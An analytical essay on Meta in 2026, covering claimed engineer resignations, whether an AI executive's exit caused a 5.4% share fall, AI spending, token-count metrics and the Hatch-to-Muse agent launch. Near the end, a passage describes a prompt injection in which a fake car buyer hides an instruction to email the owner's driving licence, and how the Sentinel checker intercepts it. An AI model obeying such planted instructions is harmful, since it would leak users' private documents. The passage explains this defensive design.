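The claim that Meta suffered a wave of resignations comes mainly from Gergely's summer 2026 article *Meta’s self-inflicted resignation-wave*. He wrote that Meta was losing top talent in engineering and product management, and blamed the layoffs and forced transfers. He repeated the claim a couple of weeks later in *Meta wanted to reduce teams by 60% because of AI*, but that article refers back to the first, so it does not count as a second source.

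His best evidence is a change in how Meta treated people who resigned. Long-serving engineers told him that the company used to let them go without a counter-offer, but was now offering some of them retention grants, which are company shares that employees receive in instalments only if they stay. Gergely talked about these offers to seven engineers at staff or principal level, which are senior grades for engineers who don't manage anyone. The grants ranged from $400,000 to more than $1 million over three years, and the largest went to people with offers from Anthropic or OpenAI. The decision to start spending this much suggests that Meta was worried about losing engineers.

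Several of the people Gergely describes left despite the money Meta offered. Meta had moved one engineer to data labelling against their wishes, and the engineer decided to go to Google for less pay. Meta then offered a large grant, Google raised its offer, and the engineer left with more money than either company had first proposed. Of three engineers with offers from Anthropic, two turned down grants of over $1 million from Meta. The third accepted, then left for Anthropic a month later and gave up the grant.

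Gergely also shows how layoffs can drive out people who keep their jobs. An engineer who worked on AI infrastructure began looking for work a few weeks before 20 May, expecting a 50% chance of being cut. The engineer kept the job but by then had offers from Google and a start-up. After getting a supportive new manager, the engineer decided to stay, then reconsidered a month later when the start-up improved its offer. In Britain, where employers must notify staff who may lose their jobs in mass layoffs, Meta withdrew a good share of the notices after a few weeks, but those employees had already started looking elsewhere.

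These accounts make it very plausible that Meta lost senior engineers because of what it did in the spring, but they don't show how many. People who have resigned, or want to, are more likely to talk to a journalist who has been criticising their employer. Gergely was not neutral, since he ended the article by urging other companies to hire from Meta. The seven engineers also knew of no such offers to colleagues in more junior grades, so the problem may have been concentrated in the senior ones. The grants may also partly reflect how badly Anthropic and OpenAI wanted these people, which would have raised the cost of keeping them even if Meta's staff had been content.

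Pay alone could also cause a cluster of departures. Meta's share price was around $200 in March 2022 and March 2023, and about $540 when Gergely wrote. Shares worth $100,000 when granted had become worth $270,000. As those grants run out, an employee's yearly pay drops unless Meta replaces them generously. Gergely's sources disagreed about whether it would. Some engineers were waiting for the next round of grants before deciding whether to leave, and managers had persuaded one engineer to stay until the end of the year by hinting at a large grant around January. People had also talked of a "brain drain" at Meta before. Fortune (2024) covered an earlier group of exits and suggested that their timing might be cyclical.

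The most useful baseline comes from 2025, the year before the overhaul, when the investment firm SignalFire found that two engineers had joined Meta for each one who left over the previous year (Semafor, *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows*). But around the same time, Tom's Hardware's *Despite $2M salaries, Meta can't keep AI staff* quoted a venture capitalist, Deedy Das, who had heard of three people leaving for OpenAI or Anthropic in one week. Both can be true, since a company with tens of thousands of engineers can lose several famous ones and still grow. SignalFire's ratio also doesn't give the departure rate, because it would be the same if 1,000 engineers left and 2,000 joined, or if 5,000 left and 10,000 joined.

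Meta's quarterly results give its headcount but not its resignations. The company had 78,865 employees at the end of 2025, according to Meta (2026). The number fell by 879 in the first quarter of 2026 and by 2,514 in the second, even before most of the May layoffs entered the count. The decline nearly tripled, which looks like a wave until one considers what goes into it:

change in headcount = hires − resignations − dismissals

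Meta was also hiring less. In April it dropped plans to fill 6,000 open roles, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Tells Staff It Will Cut 10% of Jobs* (2026). If 3,000 people left in each quarter, Meta would have hired 2,121 in the first and 486 in the second, and the whole difference between the quarters would come from hiring, not from a rise in resignations. Third-quarter headcount can't show whether resignations rose either, because Meta expected most of the 8,000 laid-off employees to drop out of the count by the end of September but didn't say exactly how many. A proper test would divide the number of resignations at each level by the average number of staff at that level and compare the result with the same months of earlier years, but Meta has not published the figures it holds on this.

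Gergely's claim covers product managers as well as engineers, but every individual he describes is an engineer. Even if he is right about the engineers, which seems likely for the senior ones, he offers no evidence that people in Dalton Smith's line of work were leaving in unusual numbers.

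## Did her departure cause the fall in Meta's share price?

On 17 June 2026, the day Dalton Smith announced her departure, Meta's shares fell 5.4%, from $600.21 to about $568. Some articles connected the two events. In *Meta Platforms (NASDAQ: META) Stock Price Slides Over 5% As Key AI Executive Departs*, Prior (2026) wrote that her exit had "rattled investors" and that wider gloom about technology shares made the fall worse. Prior quoted no investor or analyst and did not say when the shares began to fall. Prior also treated her team as central to putting AI into Meta's consumer products, but the team built tools for staff.

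*Meta AI Restructuring Executive Emily Dalton Smith Resigns Following Decade of Leadership* (Raghunath, 2026) was more careful, saying only that the shares were "in focus" after her announcement. But it reported the 5% fall just above that sentence, and many readers would have concluded that her announcement caused the fall.

On another investor site, *Meta Platforms (NASDAQ:META) Trading Down 5.4% Following Insider Selling* (Kearing, 2026) attributed the fall to share sales by Javier Olivan, Meta's chief operating officer. Two days before the fall, Olivan had sold 1,398 shares for about $839,000 under a plan arranged in advance. His sales can't have moved the price, because they were equal to only 0.007% of the almost 20 million Meta shares traded on the 17th. A pre-arranged sale is also little evidence of what an executive thinks of the company that week. Both explanations assume that a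 piece of Meta news caused the fall because it came at around the same time.

### What else happened that day

The whole American stock market fell on 17 June because of projections from the Federal Reserve, the country's central bank. The Fed left interest rates unchanged, but nine of 18 policymakers expected at least one rise in 2026. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, was slightly up before the projections came out and closed down 1.2%, according to AP's *US stocks sink on worries about a possible hike to interest rates* (2026).

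Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink after hawkish signals from Fed* (2026) reported that all 11 sectors of the index fell. Communication services, which includes Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell most, by 2.98%, while industrial companies lost 0.12%. Every member of the "Magnificent Seven" (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla) fell by at least 1%.

Higher interest rates tend to hurt companies whose profits lie far in the future. If investors want a return of 8% a year, a profit of $100 due in ten years is worth $46.32 today (100 ÷ 1.08^10). If they want 8.25%, it is worth $45.26, or 2.3% less. The same change lowers the value of a profit due next year by only about 0.2%. Meta was spending heavily on data centres that would take years to pay for themselves, so a rise in rates was likely to hurt it more than a company whose profits come sooner.

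The timing doesn't let us separate the effect of the Fed's news from that of Dalton Smith's departure, because both may have reached investors within the same hour. The Fed releases its projections at 2 p.m. New York time, and dpa-AFX's *Worries About Higher Interest Rates Lead To Late-Day Slump On Wall Street* (2026) describes sharp swings straight afterwards, followed by heavy selling. Paul's first report for Reuters carries no time of day, but it must have come out before The News International's version of 2.59 p.m.

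Minute-by-minute share prices for Meta and Alphabet would help show whether her exit caused the fall. It would be a plausible cause if Meta's shares dropped 3% just after the Reuters report while Alphabet's hardly moved, but an unlikely one if both slid together from 2 p.m.

None of the other Meta news from around that date explains the fall well. The German article *KI-Suche sorgt für Euphorie* (2026) ("AI search causes euphoria") reported that an American bank saw billions of dollars of potential in Meta's new AI search feature. That news should have pushed the shares up. Reports that Meta had signed new computing deals with the data-centre company Crusoe appeared on 18 June, the day after the fall.

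Zuckerberg's admission that Meta had made mistakes in reorganising its workforce was already public. Allwork.Space's *Meta Made Mistakes Reshaping Workforce Around AI, Zuckerberg Tells Employees* (2026) carried the Reuters story on Monday 15 June. Olivan sold his shares at $600 that day, and the price was still $600 at Tuesday's close. Investors may have reacted on the previous Friday, when Zuckerberg wrote the memo, but they don't seem to have rushed to sell at the start of the week. It would be odd if they stayed calm about the chief executive's admission but sold because one of Meta's product managers left.

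### Measuring the part that belongs to Meta

Economists who study how news affects a share price first remove the part of the movement that the market would explain anyway. What remains is the abnormal return:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α is the share's average daily return when the market doesn't move, usually close to zero, and β is how strongly the share tends to follow the market. A share with a β of 1.3 typically falls 1.3% when the market falls 1%. Researchers estimate both from data before the event, often several months of daily prices.

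Meta's return on 17 June was −5.4%. The table compares it with three predictions, all with α set to zero. The β of 1.3 is an illustrative assumption, not an estimate from Meta's past prices. The last row uses only the other companies in Meta's sector, because the sector's 2.98% fall includes Meta's own. Assuming Meta made up a fifth of the sector, the other companies fell by about 2.4%.

| Comparison | Predicted return | Abnormal return | Value of the abnormal part |
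|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500, β of 1 | −1.2% | −4.2% | $63 billion |
| S&P 500, β of 1.3 | −1.6% | −3.9% | $58 billion |
| Rest of the sector | −2.4% | −3.1% | $46 billion |

The dollar figures assume roughly 2.5 billion Meta shares across both classes, which made the company worth about $1.5 trillion the day before and put the loss at about $82 billion. Adjusting for the market or the sector removes between a quarter and almost half of that loss.

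An abnormal fall of 3% or 4% is large, but it does happen without dramatic news. If Meta's abnormal returns followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.7 percentage points, they would lie within 1.7 points of zero on most days. Meta would then have a fall of at least 3.9% (2.3 standard deviations) on about three trading days a year, and one of at least 3.1% (1.8 standard deviations) on about nine.

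So something specific to Meta, or to companies very like it, probably lowered Meta's share price. The test can't identify the cause, because a large fund selling its Meta shares that afternoon would produce the same abnormal return as bad news about an executive.

### Could one executive be worth $46 billion?

If her exit caused even the smallest loss estimated in the table, $46 billion, investors must have believed that losing her would cost Meta's shareholders that much. A rough calculation shows that this is hard to believe.

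Meta had about 67,500 employees left after the May layoffs. If each costs $400,000 a year, an invented but plausible figure, the total is $27 billion. If the tools her team was building would save a tenth of that, or $2.7 billion a year, and her departure delayed them by six months, Meta would lose $1.35 billion, about 3% of $46 billion. A loss of the full $46 billion would require a delay of about 17 years.

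The better argument for a large effect is that investors might have inferred from her exit that the head of product, who had seen the reorganisation plan from inside, thought it was failing. If a successful reorganisation would add $200 billion to Meta's value, and investors lowered its chance of success from 60% to 55% on the news, Meta's value should fall by $10 billion, or less than 1%. For it to fall by $46 billion, investors would have to lower the chance by 23 percentage points because of a memo that gave no reason for her leaving and said she would help with the transition.

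Her departure probably explains a small part of the abnormal loss at most, and quite possibly none of it. Some traders and automated trading programs react to headlines before anyone has worked out what they mean, and "AI executive leaves" is a bad headline for a company spending so much on AI. But such reactions often fade once people read the story.

### What investors were worried about

Meta's spending on data centres and chips was a much larger worry for investors in June. In January the company had forecast capital expenditure of $115–135 billion for 2026, and in April it raised the range to $125–145 billion. It reported spending $72 billion in 2025, so even the bottom of the new range meant an increase of more than 70%.

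Spending of this kind uses up cash long before it shows fully in profits. When Meta pays $10 billion for servers, the money leaves immediately, but accountants spread the cost over the years in which the servers will be in use. A company can therefore report excellent profits while its cash runs down. Investors watch this through free cash flow:

free cash flow = cash from operations − capital expenditure

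In 2025 Meta's operations produced $115.8 billion in cash, which left $43.6 billion after capital expenditure. If they produced the same amount in 2026, Meta would spend between $9 billion and $29 billion more than it took in, based on the April range for capital expenditure. To break even, it would need between 8% and 25% more cash from operations. The company could borrow or use its savings to cover a gap, but it would have less for share buybacks and dividends.

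In her April memo, Janelle Gale described the layoffs partly as a way to offset Meta's other investments. At the same invented cost of $400,000 per employee, cutting 8,000 jobs saves $3.2 billion a year. That is a little over 2% of Meta's planned capital expenditure for 2026, and the company had just raised that forecast by three times the amount saved. The layoffs could show investors that managers were watching costs, but the savings were too small to pay for the data centres.

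The market's behaviour over the following weeks fits worry about AI spending better than worry about Dalton Smith's departure. On 22 June, Alphabet and Amazon, which had no connection with her, were on course to lose billions of dollars in market value because of concern about the cost of AI, according to Reuters' *U.S. tech megacaps slide as SpaceX extends slump, AI expense concerns grow* (2026).

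龙 (Long Yue) reported in *美股连跌的“核心逻辑”* ("The 'core logic' behind the falls in US shares") that by late June the Magnificent Seven had together lost about $3 trillion in a month. A fund that holds only those seven was down 13%, its worst month since it opened in 2023, while a fund that holds the rest of the S&P 500 had gained 2.6%. Investors were moving money from companies that pay for AI infrastructure to those that sell it, such as makers of memory chips.

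The same article suggests that interest rates were not the only cause. In the last full week of June, oil prices and long-term interest rates both fell, which normally helps technology shares, yet all seven companies lost between 3% and 8%. Many investment funds had bought the same seven shares over three years, and when some began to sell, the falling prices encouraged others to follow. In such a market, a company's shares can drop sharply even when little has happened at the company.

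Worry about AI spending lasted into July. The Magnificent 7 stocks lost $787 billion in value in one day, their biggest one-day loss in over a year, after Alphabet and Tesla reported heavy spending on AI infrastructure (Revell, 2026, *Magnificent 7 stocks shed hundreds of billions amid AI spending fears*). Revell also mentioned uncertainty about the war with Iran. Meta had not yet published its own results.

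### The case that the spending pays

Meta's defenders could point to advertising, which brings in nearly all of its revenue. Raghunath, whose article linked the share price to Dalton Smith, also noted that in the first quarter Meta's revenue rose 33% to $56.3 billion, its operating margin was 41% and it showed 19% more adverts. These figures suggest that the average advert earned about 12% more (1.33 ÷ 1.19 = 1.12).

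AI can raise both numbers. Better recommendations keep people on Instagram longer, so they see more adverts. Better predictions of who will buy make each advert more valuable. Suppose a shoe shop will pay $20 for each sale that comes from its adverts. If one viewer in 1,000 buys, showing the advert once is worth 2 cents to Meta. If a better model finds likelier buyers and the rate rises to 1.1 in 1,000, it is worth 2.2 cents, and Meta earns 10% more from the same number of adverts.

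Such gains are worth a lot to a company of Meta's size, whose first-quarter revenue is equivalent to about $225 billion a year. If $135 billion of equipment lasts six years, it costs $22.5 billion a year, not counting electricity and staff. A lasting 10% rise in revenue would cover that, and Meta's revenue was growing by more than 30% a year.

But not all of that growth came from AI. Some would have come anyway from more users, a stronger economy or extra advertising space in newer apps such as Threads. Meta would also have to make a similar gain for each further year of spending on this scale. And the systems behind the first-quarter results ran mostly on data centres from earlier years, so those results show that past spending on AI paid off. They are weaker evidence that the $125–145 billion that worried investors in June will pay off too.

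## What happened to the AI programme after she left?

Meta kept reorganising work around AI agents after June. By September, other executives were making the most visible decisions about the tools employees used, and none of the main announcements involved the assistant Dalton Smith had hoped to improve.

### Her team and Metamate

Meta had not named a successor when she announced her departure. Three accounts of its internal AI from September neither name one nor mention Metamate: Pearl (2026), *Meta Is Reportedly Sending Mixed Messages to Employees on Tokenmaxxing*; 龙, *Meta宣布调整AI绩效考核标准，“刷Token”行为被明确否定* ("Meta changes its AI performance criteria and explicitly rejects token-padding"); and The Next Web, *Meta is dropping Google Chat for Slack*. It therefore remains unclear who took over the team and whether it survived as a separate group.

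What happened to the features she promised for 1 June is just as uncertain. Particle.news' *Meta Product Executive Leading Metamate Consolidation to Leave* reported only that her group had expected to have them ready by then. Meta said in June that it was still building AI tools into Metamate, which is consistent with an on-time, partial or late launch. There is no report that Meta renamed or closed the assistant, so the simplest assumption is that it continued alongside newer tools.

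Meta gave Alex Schultz some of the groundwork for such an assistant. It moved him from chief marketing officer to the new post of chief data officer, according to Axios' *Meta names Alex Schultz first-ever chief data officer*. He wanted to build a "context layer", his term for the knowledge about the company that a model needs to reason accurately. His priority for the first six months was a "semantic" layer across Meta's data warehouse, a shared set of definitions for the figures in it.

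An employee might ask an assistant how many people in Brazil used Threads last week. One table might count accounts, another devices, and a third might leave out anyone who closed the app within a few seconds. An assistant that picks a table by its name could answer 9 million to one employee and 11 million to another, and both queries would run without an error. With a semantic layer, the software looks up the approved meaning of "weekly user" and the matching table before writing the query. The dashboards in Dalton Smith's May memo would have needed something like this. But Schultz reports to Javier Olivan, the chief operating officer, not Bosworth, and Axios did not describe him as her successor.

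### Hatch

Over the summer Meta gave its employees another agent, called Hatch. Pearl, relying on reporting by WIRED, wrote on 3 September that staff had had access for several weeks and that Meta was encouraging but not requiring them to use it. According to SiliconANGLE, employees used Hatch to operate other companies' applications and browse the internet. Meta Superintelligence Labs, Alexandr Wang's division, developed Hatch, so the agent came from outside Dalton Smith's old team.

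This kind of agent can click buttons and fill in fields, so it can use a website that nobody has connected to it in advance. The drawback is cost, since Hatch used more tokens than ordinary chatbots and coding tools, according to Pearl.

Some employees liked Hatch. Others distrusted it because software had recorded their clicks and keystrokes until June, and some feared that layoffs would follow if Hatch worked well. Gergely had described the same fear more generally, saying that people who have seen colleagues lose their jobs to AI may feel secure only until the next model comes out. This is awkward for a company testing an agent on its own staff, because the people best placed to report the agent's mistakes have a reason not to.

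### Slack and the outside tools

At the beginning of September, Wang told employees in a memo that Meta would move its internal messaging from Google Chat to Slack, which belongs to the software company Salesforce. He called Slack "the strongest platform available today for agents" and, according to The Next Web, cited its conversational interface, its developer tools and the many other products that connect to it.

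A chat service such as Slack can be a convenient place for an agent to work. If an employee mentions the agent in a conversation about a delayed advertising campaign, Slack passes the message to the agent's software. The agent reads the earlier messages, looks up the campaign in another system and posts its answer below the question. Colleagues who know the client can then correct the answer, which they couldn't do if the employee had asked in a private window. But the agent also picks up any guesses and outdated figures in the conversation.

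The move may have reduced the need for a single assistant. Dalton Smith had wanted Metamate to be the starting point for all kinds of work, whereas in Slack an employee can use several agents without leaving the conversation. The two plans are compatible, since Metamate could be one of those agents, but neither The Next Web nor Pearl reported whether it is.

The Next Web was sceptical of the choice, arguing that Meta had picked the largest collection of existing connections rather than the best chat tool. It contrasted this with France, which is moving its ministries to state-controlled systems. The French messaging service has more than 600,000 users but no comparable range of agents. Meta has the engineers to build its own connections, so it presumably chose existing ones to save time.

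Meta was trying to depend less on other companies' coding tools. It had set strict limits on how engineers in Applied AI could use Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, according to internal guidelines seen by The Information. In one memo, Meta told teams to pause some tasks because output from those models might get into its training data and cause "serious escalations with partner companies".

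An engineer writing a difficult coding problem to train Meta's model might innocently ask Claude Code for a sample solution. If the solution goes into the training set, Meta's model learns to reproduce Claude's answer. Training one model on another's output is called distillation, and AI companies generally forbid customers to use it to build a competing product. The engineers best able to improve Meta's coding agent therefore had to be the most careful when using the agents they preferred.

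### The end of token counting

On 1 September Maher Saba and another executive, Santosh Janardhan, sent new guidance on performance to engineers across the company. The memo said that Meta "will not use AI adoption dashboards or token counts to evaluate impact". According to 龙, who relied on a report in The Information, managers were to consider the quality and speed of people's work and the complexity and scope of the problems they took on. The guidance also dropped instructions to use AI for particular tasks and references to particular AI tools.

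Citing WIRED, Cornelißen (2026) reported in *Meta streicht den Tokenzähler aus der Bewertung* ("Meta drops the token counter from reviews") that Meta had removed "usage of AI" and the label "AI Native" from its review criteria. Employees could now achieve results with "AI or other means". Meta's spokesperson Tracy Clayton called this a clarification, saying the company had always judged people by their contributions and had never used such labels in reviews. Some employees disagreed.

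There is evidence for both versions. In April, Bosworth had already warned staff not to use AI tools for their own sake and had written that token use was no measure of impact. But Meta's performance system tracked token use and AI-assisted coding among hundreds of other figures, according to 龙, and in 2025 the company had tried to turn AI adoption into a game. An engineer who knew that the system tracked token use could reasonably ignore Bosworth's guidance.

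Employees also competed without official encouragement. In April, Munis (2026) reported that one employee had built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics", which listed the 250 heaviest users of tokens and gave them titles such as "Token Legend" and "Cache Wizard". Zuckerberg was not among the 250. Gergely found that developers at Microsoft and Salesforce were also inflating their token use.

A measure tends to stop being useful when people treat it as a target, a problem economists call Goodhart's law. Promoting Hatch while rewarding token use would have made the figures even less informative, because a browsing agent can use far more tokens than a chatbot to find the same train fare.

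Token counts are a poor guide to cost, too. AI companies usually charge more for text that a model writes than for text it reads, and much less for text it has recently read and kept in a cache. If those prices were $25, $5 and $0.50 per million tokens, one employee could cost Meta fifty times as much as another who used the same number of tokens.

Cost was probably one reason for the change. In June Meta was building a system to track employees' AI spending in real time, set budgets and send alerts about sudden increases, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Plans to Crack Down on Employee Token Use* (2026). About 6,000 employees received the memo on 9 June. Pearl also mentions a *Financial Times* report from that month that Google had restricted Meta's use of its models. So for part of the summer, Meta was preparing to limit token use while its engineers believed they should maximise it.

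The other reason is that the campaign had largely succeeded. According to the September memo, 93% of code changes were made with the help of agents. When nearly every change involves an agent, adoption no longer distinguishes good engineers from weak ones. Changes vary in size, so the figure doesn't show how much of the work agents were doing. Saba and Janardhan wrote that adoption was not a goal in itself and that they wanted better work and faster improvements.

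### Managers, layoffs and Bosworth

Software can count tokens, but applying the new criteria means judging the quality and difficulty of each engineer's work, so a manager has to read some of it and talk to colleagues. If that takes three hours per engineer, a manager with 50 engineers needs 150 hours for one round of reviews, or nearly four working weeks. A manager with 20 engineers needs 60 hours.

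Ten days after the memo, Hale (2026) reported in *Meta is begging some employees to step up and become managers again* that Meta wanted more managers for its AI work. "Begging" is the headline's word, but the appeal is a clear retreat from the spring, when the company was removing managers and giving those who remained up to 50 people each. It also fits Bosworth's promise in June to limit each manager to about 20 people.

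Under the new cap, Applied AI would need 325 managers instead of 130, and 17 people above them instead of three, but it would still have three levels of management, counting the head of the unit. Meta could therefore give up its very large teams and keep the flatter structure that Janelle Gale had announced in May.

Zuckerberg's forecast of no more company-wide layoffs in 2026 held at least into September. When Pearl wrote about Hatch, employees feared further cuts, but Meta had called off planning for the November round. In November, unnamed employees told the *Guardian* that some content-moderation teams had shrunk by half or more. Such cuts don't contradict Zuckerberg's forecast, which covered only company-wide layoffs.

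Meta's history gives little reason to treat its cuts or pauses as final. According to Gergely, by 2025 the company had hired enough people to reverse the cuts of 2022 and 2023.

Bosworth was still instructing employees about AI in August, when he told them not to treat the time it saved as time off. But in September, Saba and Janardhan announced the new review criteria, and Wang announced the move to Slack. These announcements suggest that authority over employees' AI tools was spread among several executives, which can't have made it easier to combine those tools in one assistant. They don't show that Bosworth had lost control of AI for Work, since Saba's unit belonged to the programme and Wang had an obvious interest in where agents could run.

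### From Hatch to Muse

Hatch turned out to be a trial version of a consumer product. In August, The Information's *Meta Plans to Launch ‘Hatch’ AI Agent Platform in Coming Weeks* reported that a consumer launch was near, and on 8 September Meta released the agent in the United States as Muse. Muse is free, with plans at $20 and $100 a month for heavier use, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026).

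Users give Muse a task in its own app or in WhatsApp, and it can keep working after they close the app. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) lists booking travel, lowering a bill and selling a car among Muse's uses. Each user has their own virtual machine, a simulated computer in Meta's data centre, on which the agent runs. It remembers details from earlier conversations, such as a friend's diet, and can use stored passwords without seeing them.

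A second system on the same machine, Sentinel, controls what Muse may do. Suppose Muse is selling someone's car, and a person posing as a buyer sends a message with a hidden instruction to email a copy of the owner's driving licence. If the model follows the instruction and tries to send the file, the request goes to Sentinel, which can allow it, block it or ask the owner. Meta's customer-support bot lacked this kind of separate check when attackers used it to take over Instagram accounts.

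Sentinel might still let the licence through if the owner has already allowed Muse to send documents for this sale. Meta calls Sentinel an agent too, so it may rely on a model that can make mistakes. Asking the owner about every action would not solve the problem, because people who see dozens of requests a day start approving them without reading. Meta's executives told Axios they had this in mind when they let Muse carry out less risky tasks without asking again.

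Paul reported on the day of the launch that Meta had released the agent despite internal concerns about how it handled sensitive personal data. Meta lets users choose which services Muse can reach and keeps their conversations out of its advertising systems, but it may use what they type to train its models unless they opt out. The company promised a version by the end of the year that would encrypt everything with a key only the user holds.

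On 21 October, Zuckerberg said more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). That is an average of over 230,000 a day since the launch. Like Meta's figure for daily use of Metamate, the number of accounts is weak evidence of how much people rely on the agent.

Paul described Muse as part of Meta's attempt to earn money outside advertising and to build a business on its investments, which it expected to exceed $130 billion in 2026. Subscriptions alone won't recover that money soon. If 2% of those 10 million people paid $20 a month, Meta would receive $48 million a year. It would need more than 540 million subscribers at that price to match one year's investment. Wang told Axios that the subscriptions helped cover computing costs and that Meta was looking at ways to earn money from shopping.

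Businesses may pay more. On 28 September Meta (2026) announced the Meta Enterprise Platform, with Chirantan "CJ" Desai joining as its chief. The platform combines Muse with Meta's existing Business Agent, a coding agent called Muse Code, and an interface that lets other companies' software use Meta's AI, according to Telecompaper's *Meta to launch Enterprise Platform incorporating Muse AI and B2B messaging agent*. The next day, Meta's *The Future Is for Everyone* (2026) introduced Muse for Small Business, which works in the background on a firm's goals. A cheaper model, Muse Ember, followed in November.

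An assistant with a memory, a coding agent and connections to office software sounds much like what Dalton Smith had promised Meta's employees, but most companies that sell AI to businesses offer the same combination, so the resemblance is weak evidence of a common origin. Employees did test Muse under the name Hatch, a well-documented link between the internal tools and the public products. Telecompaper does not list Metamate among the platform's parts, and neither Meta's launch text for Muse nor the reports on it credit Dalton Smith's team with any of the work.
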